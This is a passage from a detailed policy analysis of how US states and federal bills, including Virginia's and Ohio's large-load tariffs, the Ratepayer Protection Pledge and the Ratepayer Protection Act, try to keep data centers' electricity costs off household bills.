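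Virginia's order also has evidence on whether data centers had been paying their share. Dominion's cost study for 2024 calculated the return from each customer class, meaning what the class pays above its costs as a percentage of Dominion's investment in serving it. The customers who will move into GS-5 produced a return of 6.28 percent, lower than any class except outdoor lighting. The large customers who will stay in their old class, GS-4, produced 20.75 percent. For transmission alone, the figures were 3.01 and 22.41 percent, although the study split transmission costs among the classes using a different formula from the one Virginia uses to set transmission rates.

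This is hard to reconcile with JLARC's conclusion a year earlier that Virginia's rates allocated costs appropriately. However, the customers who most clearly overpaid were other large users, not households.

The commission put off correcting the imbalance. It told Dominion to develop at least three new formulas for dividing the cost of power plants and to bring them to its next rate review, in 2027. It postponed transmission costs to a separate case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the delay in its title. The group campaigns against Dominion's influence, but its description is fair, because Virginia set rules for data centers that leave before deciding how much operating data centers should pay.

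The order also leaves many existing data centers partly outside the new rules. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers who sign and begin service on or after January 1, 2027. Customers that Dominion was already serving before 2016 don't have to pay the minimums. The commission reasoned that older customers pose different risks. That is plausible, but Virginia already had the world's largest cluster of data centers before it wrote these rules.

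A less noticed decision by the commission may help households sooner. Dominion had included its full forecast of spending on data centers in its proposed rates for 2026 and 2027. The commission allowed only the part backed by signed service agreements or by construction letters that developers had signed or were about to sign. If more data centers arrive, Dominion can ask to recover the extra spending later.

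### A 300 MW contract for a 150 MW data center

Suppose a developer contracts for 300 MW and its data center never draws more than 150 MW. Under an 85 percent minimum, the utility bills the developer for at least 0.85 × 300 = 255 MW. At a hypothetical price of $10 per kilowatt per month for using the wires, each megawatt costs $120,000 a year, so the developer pays $30.6 million a year instead of the $18 million it would owe for 150 MW. If the utility built for the full 300 MW and needs $36 million a year to pay for it, the minimum reduces the shortfall from $18 million to $5.4 million.

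In Virginia, the same site would also pay for 60 percent of its contracted generation, or 180 MW. That leaves 120 MW of planned generation without a committed buyer, although Dominion could sell surplus power in PJM's market. With 36 months' notice, the developer could cut its contracted demand by 20 percent, to 240 MW, at no cost. Its minimum charge for the wires would then be based on 204 MW. It could cut another 30 percent if it found a customer to take over that capacity.

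Suppose the data center closes at the end of its eighth year. The utility expected to pay for the wires over 30 years, so it still needs $36 million a year for 22 years, or $792 million. The table applies each state's exit fee to the wires alone and excludes interest.

| Rule | Developer owes | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $0 | $792 million |
| Ohio: three years of minimum charges | $91.8 million | $700.2 million |
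| Virginia: the six years left in the contract | $183.6 million | $608.4 million |

In Ohio, closing earlier would cost the developer more. According to Data Center Frontier, a customer can leave by paying the exit fee only after eight years, so one that closed after five would owe minimum charges for the remaining seven years, or $214.2 million.

The last column shows a worst case, in which nobody ever uses the equipment again. Another customer would probably use a line into a popular data center district. But if many data centers closed at once because demand for AI had fallen, there might be few companies to replace them, and that is when other customers would most need the protection.

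Collateral matters if the developer can't pay. Virginia's requirement of $1.5 million per MW comes to $450 million for this site, and Dominion releases one-fourteenth of it each year. After eight years Dominion would still hold about $193 million, enough to cover the exit fee for the wires. A company with excellent credit might have posted only $135 million at the start, leaving about $58 million after eight years, less than a third of the fee. The discount makes sense if the company's credit stays good, but in the AI industry that could change within 14 years.

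An exit fee doesn't automatically lower anyone's bill, even if the developer pays it in full. Virginia's commission has not yet decided how to treat exit fees when it sets rates. It told Dominion to report the fees it receives and propose what to do with them.

### States that acted by statute

Legislatures in Oregon, Maryland, Minnesota and Missouri have passed laws requiring their utility commissions to create separate rates for large users, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). Oregon's is the POWER Act of 2025. Maryland's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, covers customers with at least 100 MW of demand and a load factor above 80 percent. It declares that households "should not bear the financial risks" of connecting these customers, and it gave the state's investor-owned utilities a September 1, 2026 deadline.

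Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, deals more with reliability and power lines than with the price of power. It makes data centers and other large users pay the up-front costs of connecting to the grid, but legislators rejected provisions that would have required separate tariffs, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). The law also aims to make demand forecasts more credible, allocate transmission costs properly and have large users share in emergency power cuts, so that households don't bear all of them. Most Texans buy power from competing retailers, so a minimum charge for generation like Virginia's would be harder to apply there.

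Utah lets some large users get all their power from outside the utility. Under Senate Bill 132, enacted in March 2025, a planned facility that expects to reach 100 MW within five years can look for its own power if Rocky Mountain Power decides that serving the site would require major upgrades. This would keep the cost of a new power plant off other customers' bills, provided the facility doesn't later ask the utility for backup power.

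The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission wrote a model tariff for the whole state. The version it proposed in November 2025 would apply to sites of 50 MW, or to customers with 100 MW in total. It included an 80 percent minimum, a contract of at least five years, which is much shorter than Ohio's or Virginia's, and yearly contributions to the utility's hardship fund. The commission has since issued a final order with a model tariff. It reported that parties broadly agreed that customers should pay the costs they cause, though they may still disagree about what those costs are.

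Other states have stopped short of new rates. California's legislature told its commission to study whether data centers shift costs to other customers and to publish the findings by January 1, 2027. In 2026, Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' costs.

### The shrinking list in Ohio

The most visible result so far is in Ohio. Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts (GW), on top of about 4 GW already under signed agreements. All of central Ohio used about 4 GW at its peak in 2023, according to News From The States. After the tariff, requests fell to 13 GW. By February 2026 they were down to 5.6 GW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?* (Tomich, 2026). BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) still used the 13 GW figure in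 November, so the two numbers may refer to different stages as well as different dates.

AEP Ohio considers this proof that the tariff is screening out speculative projects, and it probably is. Requesting power used to cost developers little, so some sent requests for the same project to several utilities. A developer with a serious plan can accept an 85 percent minimum more easily than one that hasn't found a tenant. But some real projects may have gone to other states, and the size of the list doesn't show how many. Manufacturers in the state say the 13 GW was still inflated.

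Stricter terms could save households money by shortening the list of proposed data centers, even if no data center ever defaults. PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so it would buy less if the forecast excluded projects that will never be built. No source has measured this effect, but it is a good reason to value these tariffs for more than their exit fees.

Nobody has yet shown that large-load tariffs made anyone's bill lower than it would have been. Most are too recent to judge: AEP Ohio's is less than a year and a half old, and Virginia's new class starts in January. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises regulators, told Utility Dive in the spring of 2026 that many states had adopted safeguards but had not yet taken on the complicated work of dividing costs, and that other customers' rates could still rise if states divided them badly. BloombergNEF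 finds stronger evidence for financial commitments than for most other policies, but it studied the queue for connections, not household bills.

### Costs outside the tariff

State tariffs have limited power over regional transmission costs. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the research firm Wood Mackenzie told St. John that utilities struggle to charge these costs to individual customers, because complex regional formulas allocate them. The Illinois attorney general's office raised this problem when it challenged Commonwealth Edison's proposed agreements with data centers. In response to such concerns, AEP says it designed its tariffs to make large customers "pay their fair share" and to protect existing customers from the cost of grid upgrades. That defense is reasonable for upgrades on AEP's own system, but the tariffs don't protect AEP customers from paying a share of a line that PJM approved for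 data centers in Virginia.

It is even harder for states to protect other customers from higher market prices. Virginia's minimum charge for generation excludes what Dominion pays for PJM capacity, and including it would not lower the auction price for everyone else. PUCO later ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from data centers' effects on energy prices. The commission may be able to separate the two groups when the utility buys power for them, but it can't stop a regional auction from clearing at a higher price.

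Where utilities own power plants, tariffs may also charge too little for new ones. Hertz-Shargel's 2025 analysis found that none of the large-load tariffs then in force would fully recover the cost of the new gas plants that data centers would need. He added that some utilities have since come closer to full recovery. In Wisconsin, We Energies proposed an option under which data centers would contract for power from two planned gas plants, while ordinary customers would still pay 25 percent of the construction cost, plus fuel. Two of the data centers planned there would together use as much power as all of the utility's households, so a mistake about either one would be expensive.

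A utility can also negotiate a confidential contract with a single customer instead of publishing a tariff. Outsiders then can't compare the price with the cost of service, so they might not notice a discount that other customers are paying for. The Smart Electric Power Alliance recommends published tariffs because they are transparent and consistent. But negotiated deals have advantages, and in some the customer agrees to pay for more than any standard tariff requires. Google, for example, agreed with the Minnesota utility Xcel Energy to pay for 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and 300 MW of storage, plus the grid equipment to connect them.

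In Virginia, two of Dominion's rate schedules let large customers, often data centers, buy generation at wholesale market prices, though one is open only to customers with a particular contract. Dominion and the commission's staff agreed that these schedules can shift costs to other customers if the market price is below the standard rate and participants use more power than Dominion was already going to buy on the market. Dominion argued that up to that amount the schedules protect other customers, because it doesn't own enough generation and participants take on the price risk of the power it has to buy. The commission accepted this argument but told Dominion to keep participation within that amount and report the totals to the commission's staff every year. The commission has not decided whether to make public a separate annual report on how much contracted capacity data centers give up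 or transfer to others.

Some critics think the tariffs are already too demanding. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that AEP Ohio treats its most promising customers as liabilities, and it urges the Ohio Supreme Court to reverse the tariff. It prefers rates that encourage large users who can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. This argument is strongest where a utility has spare capacity and a harsh tariff might drive away a customer who would help pay for it. It is weaker in PJM, where capacity is short.

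## The voluntary pledge and the first bills, January to May 2026

While states were writing tariffs, the White House sought a promise from the companies. Three Senate Democrats were already investigating them, and in January 2026 seven large technology companies responded with letters offering to pay for more of the power they use. *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (2026), a news story republished by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, warned that few regulations would make them keep their word. Early in the year Microsoft also announced a five-part plan, "Building Community-First AI Infrastructure."

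President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address in late February, and seven companies accepted it at the White House on March 4: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Trump said at the signing that data centers "need some P.R. help" because people expect them to raise electricity prices, according to Inside Climate News. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was not one of the seven and is not on the much longer list of signatories on the White House web page *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

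### What the companies accepted

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) sets out the March terms. The companies' main promise is to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need and pay its full cost. The power has to come from plants that are new or "otherwise additive," meaning that they add to the total supply. Otherwise, a company could buy the output of an existing nuclear plant and leave the plant's former customers to find replacement power, probably at a higher price. The companies also promise to add more capacity than they need where possible.

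The companies also agreed to pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers require, including upgrades to the shared network. They will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates even if they use less power than they planned. The minimum payments in state tariffs serve the same purpose. The other two commitments have less to do with bills. The companies will hire and train local people and, when they can, make their backup generators available to prevent blackouts.

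xAI made the most specific promise. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main supply for its supercomputer and do the same for every additional data center. In the company statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), this is the only one that gives an amount of power.

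Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), says the companies gave a "guarantee" that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. Its only two operative clauses declare that the pledge carries out national policy and record that seven companies accepted the terms. But it doesn't instruct any agency to act.

### What the pledge leaves open

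The pledge does not define the "full cost" that companies promise to pay, so a company could pay the lowest of several plausible estimates and say it had kept its word. It also does not define the "adequate" costs it mentions for network upgrades.

The promise about new power has a similar gap, because the text doesn't specify where or when the new plants have to produce. A 300 MW data center running at 80 percent of full power would use as much electricity in a year as a 960 MW solar farm generates at an average of 25 percent of its capacity. A company that paid for the farm could claim, with some justification, that it had bought all the new electricity its data center needed. But on a winter evening the farm would produce nothing, and the data center would still draw about 240 MW from other plants. In PJM, which has to buy enough capacity for its peaks, other customers could still pay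 more. The pledge also has no deadline, so a data center could rely on existing plants for years before the company's new ones were ready.

The pledge doesn't require the companies to report what they have built or paid for, name anyone to judge whether they have complied, or set a penalty if they haven't. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said at the signing that the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people. In practice, a company that broke the pledge would probably face bad publicity, but without reports it would be hard to know which companies had broken it. The Regulatory Assistance Project points out that the pledge doesn't directly change state or federal policy, but considers it a useful guide for the people negotiating actual solutions.

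A voluntary pledge has advantages. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argues that companies should be free to choose between investing in generation, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates. That flexibility is valuable where the grid has enough spare capacity that nobody needs to build a new plant. A company can also apply the same pledge in every state where it builds, without waiting for 50 legislatures or for Congress, which has limited power over retail rates.

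David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the pledge as much better than the ban on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. That comparison is a weak argument for making the pledge voluntary, because there are many options between a nonbinding promise and a ban. Several states, for example, had already written similar terms into tariffs that developers have to accept.

### The argument for state enforcement

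In July 2026, Klaus and MacCarthy argued in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the pledge covers the right subjects but needs the force of law. They said separate rates would limit cost shifts, and having companies pay for power they don't use would limit stranded costs. Those costs could be large. The research firm Sightline Climate estimates that up to half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might not materialize.

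Klaus and MacCarthy want the states to enforce the pledge, because state commissions set retail rates. They found that by July only parts of the pledge had become state law or regulation, and only in some states. They recommend that legislatures set the policy and direct the commissions to carry it out. The commissions would still have to work out the details of dividing costs, but the national association of utility commissioners or an independent body could write a model tariff for them to start from.

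Pennsylvania may have found a good way to enforce such rules. In June, Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards that require developers, among other things, to pay the full cost of new generation built for them. His administration wants to limit the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to developers that meet the standards. The state projects that the exemption will cost it more than $517 million a year by fiscal 2030–31, so a developer that ignored the standards would have a lot to lose.

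The Brookings argument is convincing for costs that a state commission controls, but weaker for wholesale prices. Klaus and MacCarthy acknowledge that wholesale prices have driven up rates across PJM, but they treat them as one factor among many and offer states little help with them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations did not influence the findings. The recommendations would impose stricter requirements on those companies, but the companies may well prefer predictable rates to the construction bans some legislatures have considered.

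Klaus and MacCarthy also doubt that protecting ratepayers would make data centers popular. In a Gallup poll they cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers, but only 15 percent of the opponents mentioned higher bills or energy costs as a reason, while half mentioned the effect on resources. If the companies signed the pledge mainly to reduce local opposition, even perfect compliance might not reduce it as much as they hoped.

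### What has happened since March

On July 23, Trump announced that many more organizations had joined the pledge. By then 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed it, according to Boak and Daly (2026) in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. NOTUS reported in *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* that all the governors are Republicans. The White House said in *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) that the pledge covered 80 percent of all power.

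That percentage measures how much of the country's electricity the signatories deliver, not how many data centers pay their full cost. The pledge's web page now reports more than 300 organizations and 263 million protected Americans, but gives no figures for plants built, upgrades paid for or rates negotiated.

On the same page, the White House responds to critics, including The Wall Street Journal, who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, buyers and sellers all help set power prices. It says all of those parties have now made commitments. The expansion fills a gap by adding utilities, which propose rates, and developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which own data centers. But the government signatories are governors, not the commissions that approve rates, and the pledge still has no penalty.

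The White House has itself had trouble getting a signed statement carried out. On the day of the expansion, a spokeswoman complained that PJM had failed to implement a statement of principles that the administration and all 13 governors in the region had signed.

Evidence about the companies' conduct is mixed. In California, the industry has opposed legislation to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the pledge were fighting state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises." This opposition suggests that some signatories prefer promises nobody can enforce, although opposing a bill doesn't break the pledge and a company could have good reasons to dislike a particular bill.

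However, Amazon, Microsoft and other developers have sided with consumers against utilities that proposed to make the public pay for some costs, according to The Information's *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities*. Developers are also offering local governments and regulators better financial terms to get new sites approved. This is closer to what the pledge describes, though local opposition gives developers a strong reason to do it even without the pledge.

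According to CleanTechnica's *Utilities & Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down* (2026), the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sees "minimal tangible progress" on data centers' effect on ratepayers. The group gave one signatory, Duke Energy, an F for keeping expensive coal plants open and building gas plants at its customers' expense. Duke joined the pledge only in the July expansion, so the grade isn't evidence of a broken promise. Nobody has published enough information to establish whether any of the original seven companies has complied.

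### Four bills compared

Some members of Congress had begun writing binding rules before the companies signed the pledge. The table compares the four main bills that came before the Ratepayer Protection Act or competed with it. The entries come from the bills' texts, except those for the SHIELD Act, which come from *Rep. Mike Levin Introduces New Bill to Stop Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Mike Levin, 2026) and Legisletter's clause-by-clause summary, *SHIELD Act*.

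| Bill (2026) | Size threshold | Who is bound | Could states refuse? | Must data centers bring their own power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD Act, January | Above 75 MW at one site | State regulators and utilities, which must consider new rules for very large customers of any kind | Yes | No, but zero-emission supply earns priority |
| GRID Act, February | 20 MW or more | Private companies that run data centers or plan to within five years | No | Yes, entirely off the grid |
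| Power for the People Act, January (Senate) and April (House) | Above 50 MW, counting one owner's sites in a utility's area | Grid operators, transmission utilities and data centers | Yes for separate rates, no for the federal queue | No, but new low-carbon supply is a condition of priority |
| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act, May | Above 50 MW at one site | Transmission providers and very large customers of any kind | No, but they keep control of retail rates | Yes, though they may stay on the grid |

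The bills' different thresholds and definitions would affect which projects they cover. If a developer built three 40 MW data centers at separate sites in one utility's area, the SHIELD Act and the Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would probably not cover them, because both add up demand only at a single site. The Power for the People Act would count them as one 120 MW data center if they had the same owner, and the GRID Act would cover each one separately. A new 120 MW steel mill would fall under the SHIELD Act and the Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act but not the other two.

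### The SHIELD and Power for the People Acts

Representatives Mike Levin and Kathy Castor introduced the SHIELD Act on January 14. It would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lets Congress set standards that states must consider but may reject. Under the new standard, utilities would treat very large customers as a separate class and recover the full cost of grid upgrades from that class, even if a customer closed or used less power than expected. States would have a year to begin their review and two years to finish it, and would then explain their decision to Congress.

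The bill exempts existing sites that need more power mainly because they are switching to electricity or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It would also have states consider giving priority to large customers that use only zero-emission power or can reduce their demand. All 13 of its cosponsors are Democrats. Its basic design is the closest of the four to that of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Castor later introduced with a Republican.

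Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act combines the same kind of optional state standard with federal rules that states could not decline. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Bill to Offset Data Centers' Impact on Energy Costs Introduced* (2026) dates his announcement to January 15, and Representative Paul Tonko introduced a House version on April 9. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026) would give FERC 180 days to require special queues for data centers that want to connect to the grid. Data centers that bring new, low-carbon supply that can be delivered to the site would go first, but only if they pay for that supply and maintain it for as long as the data center exists. The supply would also have to produce power at roughly the times the data center needs it during peak demand, so a solar farm on its own would not qualify, although one with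 enough batteries might.

The queue would also let a grid operator delay or refuse a connection that would probably make electricity or capacity less affordable for other customers. This addresses wholesale prices, which state tariffs can't control, because a data center kept off the grid until new plants are ready adds no demand to the market. Separately, FERC would have utilities charge each data center for local transmission upgrades that nobody would need without it.

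To earn priority, developers would also have to avoid diesel backup generators, pay prevailing wages and use registered apprentices, and the operators of their new power plants would have to sign agreements with unions. These conditions have little to do with protecting ratepayers, though they might have merit, and they are probably part of the reason every sponsor in both chambers is a Democrat.

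### Schiff's version of the pledge

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act on May 18. A spokesperson said the bill was meant to enforce the pledge by changing the law, according to Bloomberg Government coverage reproduced in *Sen. Schiff Introduces Legislation to Ensure Fair and Affordable Energy Costs* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (2026) settles several points that the pledge leaves open. A large customer would have to guarantee new generation that can reach its site and match its needs over time. The customer could build the plant, arrange for someone else to build it, or use smaller sources such as batteries and solar panels at many homes. It would also sign a binding agreement to cut its demand when the grid operator asks.

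Large customers would pay for 100 percent of the network upgrades that an engineering study assigns to them, with no refunds and no credits against later bills. This standard is clearer than "adequate" costs, but it could overcharge some customers. If a new line for a data center also relieved congestion around a nearby town, the data center would still pay for all of it.

One less prominent provision could address paying for data centers that don't exist yet. It would require transmission providers to produce at least one type of demand forecast that counts large customers only if they have made a real commitment, such as a service contract, collateral or substantial investment. This would matter most if PJM used that forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, which the bill does not require.

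The bill's rules cover connections to the interstate transmission system, so they would probably leave out most of Texas, where the main grid is outside FERC's control. State law could limit the plan elsewhere. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, considers the plan generally feasible but warned that many states protect utility monopolies by requiring new customers to buy all their power from the local utility. The same laws limit how far companies can keep their promise to "build, bring, or buy." A company in such a state may have to pay the utility to build the plant, so how much of the cost the company covers would depend on the rate that state regulators approve.

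Schiff's bill had no cosponsors at first. Another, narrower bill, the GRID Savings Act, would have FERC write rules requiring customers of 150 MW or more to pay for certain grid upgrades. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee published a statement supporting that bill, which describes the companies' commitment as "just a promise."

### Would an off-grid rule slow construction?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GRID Act on February 11. It was the first bipartisan proposal of this Congress on data centers and energy prices, according to *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources* (Davidson, 2026). It was also by far the strictest of the four. Starting 180 days after becoming law, the bill would bar new data centers from taking any power from the grid, even as a backup. The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation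 from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The fixed minimum fine, which comes to $365 million over a year, would fall hardest on small data centers. A 20 MW data center running at 80 percent of full power and paying 10 cents per kWh spends about $14 million a year on electricity, so its owner could hardly ignore the law. A 1,000 MW data center would spend about $700 million under the same assumptions, and a rich company might tolerate the minimum fine for a while. The bill sets no maximum, so the real penalty could be higher.

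Existing data centers would have ten years to leave the grid. Until then, the Energy Department would have to certify each year that they do not increase other customers' rates. Owners could qualify by paying credits to offset any increase. The department would have to study effects on capacity charges and local wholesale prices as well as the cost of wires, the broadest test of harm in the four bills.

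The test would be hard to apply to one data center at a time. PJM's July 2026 auction reached its price cap and still left a large shortage, so removing one 300 MW data center would probably not have lowered the price. The department could therefore find that each data center in PJM had no effect on the capacity price, even though the market monitor attributes billions of dollars in charges to all of them together.

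In February, Joseph Hoefer of the Washington firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the bill could immediately stall many projects already in development, because lenders become cautious when a project's access to power is uncertain. He thought the delay could also make the United States less competitive in AI. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* reports that analysts at the research firm Capstone expected the largest data center companies to "staunchly oppose" the bill, although companies that build independent power plants could benefit.

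Hawley answered that voters want protection from higher energy costs and would punish politicians who didn't provide it, according to E&E News. His answer implies that protecting customers from higher bills is worth some delay, but it doesn't rebut Hoefer's point about financing. Peskoe made a more practical case for the bill. He told Axios that its merit was its simplicity, because utilities that can't connect new data centers can't shift the cost of serving them to the public. Regulators wouldn't have to estimate the incremental costs of new data centers, which is an advantage because those estimates are easy to dispute.

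Hoefer's warning still looks right, because developers had finished very little of their planned private supply by mid-2026 and gas turbines were on back order. The bill defines a data center as new until it starts operating, so a half-built project that had counted on a grid connection could have only six months to find another source of power.

Supporters also leave out two ways that other customers could end up paying more. Off-grid plants would compete with utilities for turbines and natural gas, which could raise the cost of everyone else's power. And if existing data centers had to leave the grid after ten years, they would stop paying for lines and plants that utilities expected to pay off over several decades. Unless the data centers' owners kept paying or other customers took over the capacity, households could face large stranded costs. Virginia would be especially exposed because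 of its large cluster of data centers.

Craig Lawrence, an energy investor in Texas, argued that courts would overturn the bill because states regulate utilities. The sponsors anticipated this objection by declaring in the text that data centers and their power sources substantially affect interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate. The bill's main ban also applies to private companies, and the bill doesn't tell state commissions how to set rates, which probably makes it easier to defend.

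By spring the companies had stopped resisting federal legislation in general. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' coverage of Schiff's bill said the industry was working with Congress to write into law its members' commitment to pay their full cost of service. On April 29, a House subcommittee held a hearing on seven bills about data centers' energy demand, including a draft of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which drew support from both parties.

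## What the Ratepayer Protection Act says and what it would require

The House subcommittee discussed a five-page draft of the bill in April. The draft's main rule, which has hardly changed since, is that a utility's rates for a very large customer should recover the full added cost of whatever the utility builds to serve that customer. No state would have to adopt this rule, so most of the remaining text sets out how states would consider it.

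Supporters have sometimes promised more than the bill would require. In a July announcement from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the bill "will ensure that data centers pay their own way." The advocacy group Consumer Reports more accurately described adoption as optional.

### The standard, clause by clause

The bill would add a 22nd entry to PURPA's list of federal standards for retail electricity. Under its cost-recovery clause, a utility would have to set rates for a large-load customer that recover the "full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade necessary to serve" that customer. This applies even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power. The clause therefore covers both costs that would shift to other customers while a data center is running and costs that would be stranded if it closes.

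The clause doesn't stop a utility from charging more than incremental cost, so it probably sets a minimum, which would be better for households. A data center company could still argue that a rate "designed to recover" a certain cost should recover only that cost.

The clause also covers private contracts, because the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, which contains PURPA, defines a "rate" to include any contract to sell electricity to a consumer. In a state that adopted the standard, a utility couldn't avoid it by negotiating a confidential contract instead of publishing a tariff.

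A separate clause deals with customers that might not be able to pay. Before building an upgrade, the utility would have to obtain "financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost." A contribution is presumably money toward construction, while an assurance could be a cash deposit, a letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. The bill doesn't define either term, or specify how long the utility has to hold the security and whether the amount can fall as the customer pays its bills. The news site BTW notes that regulators would have to work out how to set the guarantee.

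Read literally, the clause could require much more than Virginia's new tariff, which requires at most $450 million of collateral for a 300 MW site, whatever the utility has to build there. If that site needed $900 million of new equipment, the federal standard would require $900 million in assurances or contributions.

The last clause defines a large-load customer as one whose facilities have a peak demand of at least 100 MW at a single site or campus and use their electricity mainly to run computers. The customer must also request or sign an electricity agreement on or after the day the bill becomes law.

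The bill's 100 MW threshold is four times the one in Ohio and Virginia, and a developer could stay below 100 MW by spreading a project over several sites. The bill also doesn't specify whether peak demand means the amount in the contract, a forecast, or the most the customer has ever used. The definition could affect when the bill would apply to a campus that opens at 60 MW and grows to 300 MW over several years.

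The date condition leaves out data centers that already have agreements, so companies can rely on the terms they signed. But if a data center renewed its agreement after the bill became law, the standard would seem to apply to any upgrade the utility then built for it. The bill is less clear about expansions. If an 80 MW data center added a 40 MW building, the campus would pass 100 MW, but the new agreement might cover only the new building. A state that wanted to stop developers from avoiding the standard by expanding in small steps would probably have to address this in its own rule.

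### How the definition changed

The rules on cost recovery, assurances, deadlines and exemptions are nearly identical in every version. The versions differ mainly in how they define the customer.

| Version (2026) | Customers covered | Type of agreement | Where the 100 MW has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, April 22 | Any non-residential retail customer | Contract | One site or campus, behind a single grid connection |
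| House bill, June 18 | Any non-residential consumer | Contract or other agreement | One site or campus |
| House substitute, July | Data centers only | Contract or other agreement | One site or campus |
| Senate bill, July 16 | Data centers only | Contract or other agreement | One site or campus |

Under the April draft in the U.S. Congress, a campus with two separate 60 MW grid connections would have stayed below the threshold. The June bill dropped the condition about a single connection, so the same campus would count as 120 MW. The bill also added "or other agreement," which makes it harder to avoid the standard by calling a contract something else. PURPA already defines "electric consumer" as anyone who buys electricity for a purpose other than resale.

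The June bill applied to any business with that much demand, including steel mills and chip factories. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) limits it to facilities that need power mainly for "data storage and computational applications and services." That covers AI data centers, ordinary cloud computing, and probably cryptocurrency mines, but not a 150 MW steel mill, even if the utility has to build just as much to serve it. A state that adopted the narrower standard would treat two customers that cost about the same to serve differently, which is close to the objection that manufacturers raised against Ohio's tariff.

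Davidson (2026) reported the change in *House committee narrows data center energy bill* on July 21. The committee's announcement that day still gave the June definition, so it isn't a reliable guide to which customers the bill covers.

Senator Jon Husted's version, S. 5028, has the same effect as the House substitute, although it puts the definition first. It was already limited to data centers when he introduced it on July 16. The House passed its own bill in September, after the committee had narrowed it, so that version presumably covers only data centers too.

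### What a state would have to do

In PURPA, "shall" means "shall consider," so the standard is not an order to utilities, although it reads like one. *Retail rates, distributed generation, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005*, an article about an earlier group of PURPA standards, explains that this wording had caused a lot of misunderstanding in the industry.

Under Section 111 of PURPA, a state commission must give public notice, hold a hearing, and decide whether the standard is appropriate for each utility whose rates it sets. It considers PURPA's three purposes: saving energy, using utilities' equipment efficiently, and charging equitable rates. The decision must be in writing, based on evidence from the hearing, and available to the public. The commission can then adopt the standard or decline it. If it declines a standard it found appropriate, it must publish its reasons. City-owned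 utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates must follow the same steps.

The Ratepayer Protection Act would give commissions and self-regulating utilities one year to begin this process or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. If they missed the deadlines, they would have to consider the standard in the first rate case that began more than three years after the bill became law. Section 112 of PURPA already contains this fallback, but the bill would correct its wording in the U.S. Code, which now refers only to a deadline for older standards.

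PURPA has no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Conscripting State Regulatory Authorities in a Federal Electric Rate Regulatory Scheme* (*Energy Law Journal*, 1983). Anyone can sue in state court to make a commission hold the hearing and reach a decision. A consumer group could therefore force a reluctant commission to consider the standard, but PURPA wouldn't entitle the group to the outcome it wanted.

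PURPA applies this duty only to utilities that sell more than 500 million kWh a year to retail customers, which exempts the smallest ones. A 300 MW data center can use about four times that much, so a small rural cooperative could pass the threshold by connecting one. But the test uses sales from at least two calendar years earlier. The cooperative might not have to consider the standard until the data center had been running for more than a year, long after the two had agreed on terms. A data center's departure could also do the most damage at a small cooperative, because few other customers would be left to share the unpaid costs.

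Many larger utilities would be exempt for a different reason. The bill excuses a utility from the deadlines if, before the bill became law, any of the following had happened:

- the state had put the standard, or a "comparable" one, into effect for that utility
- the commission had held a proceeding to consider doing so
- the state legislature had voted on it

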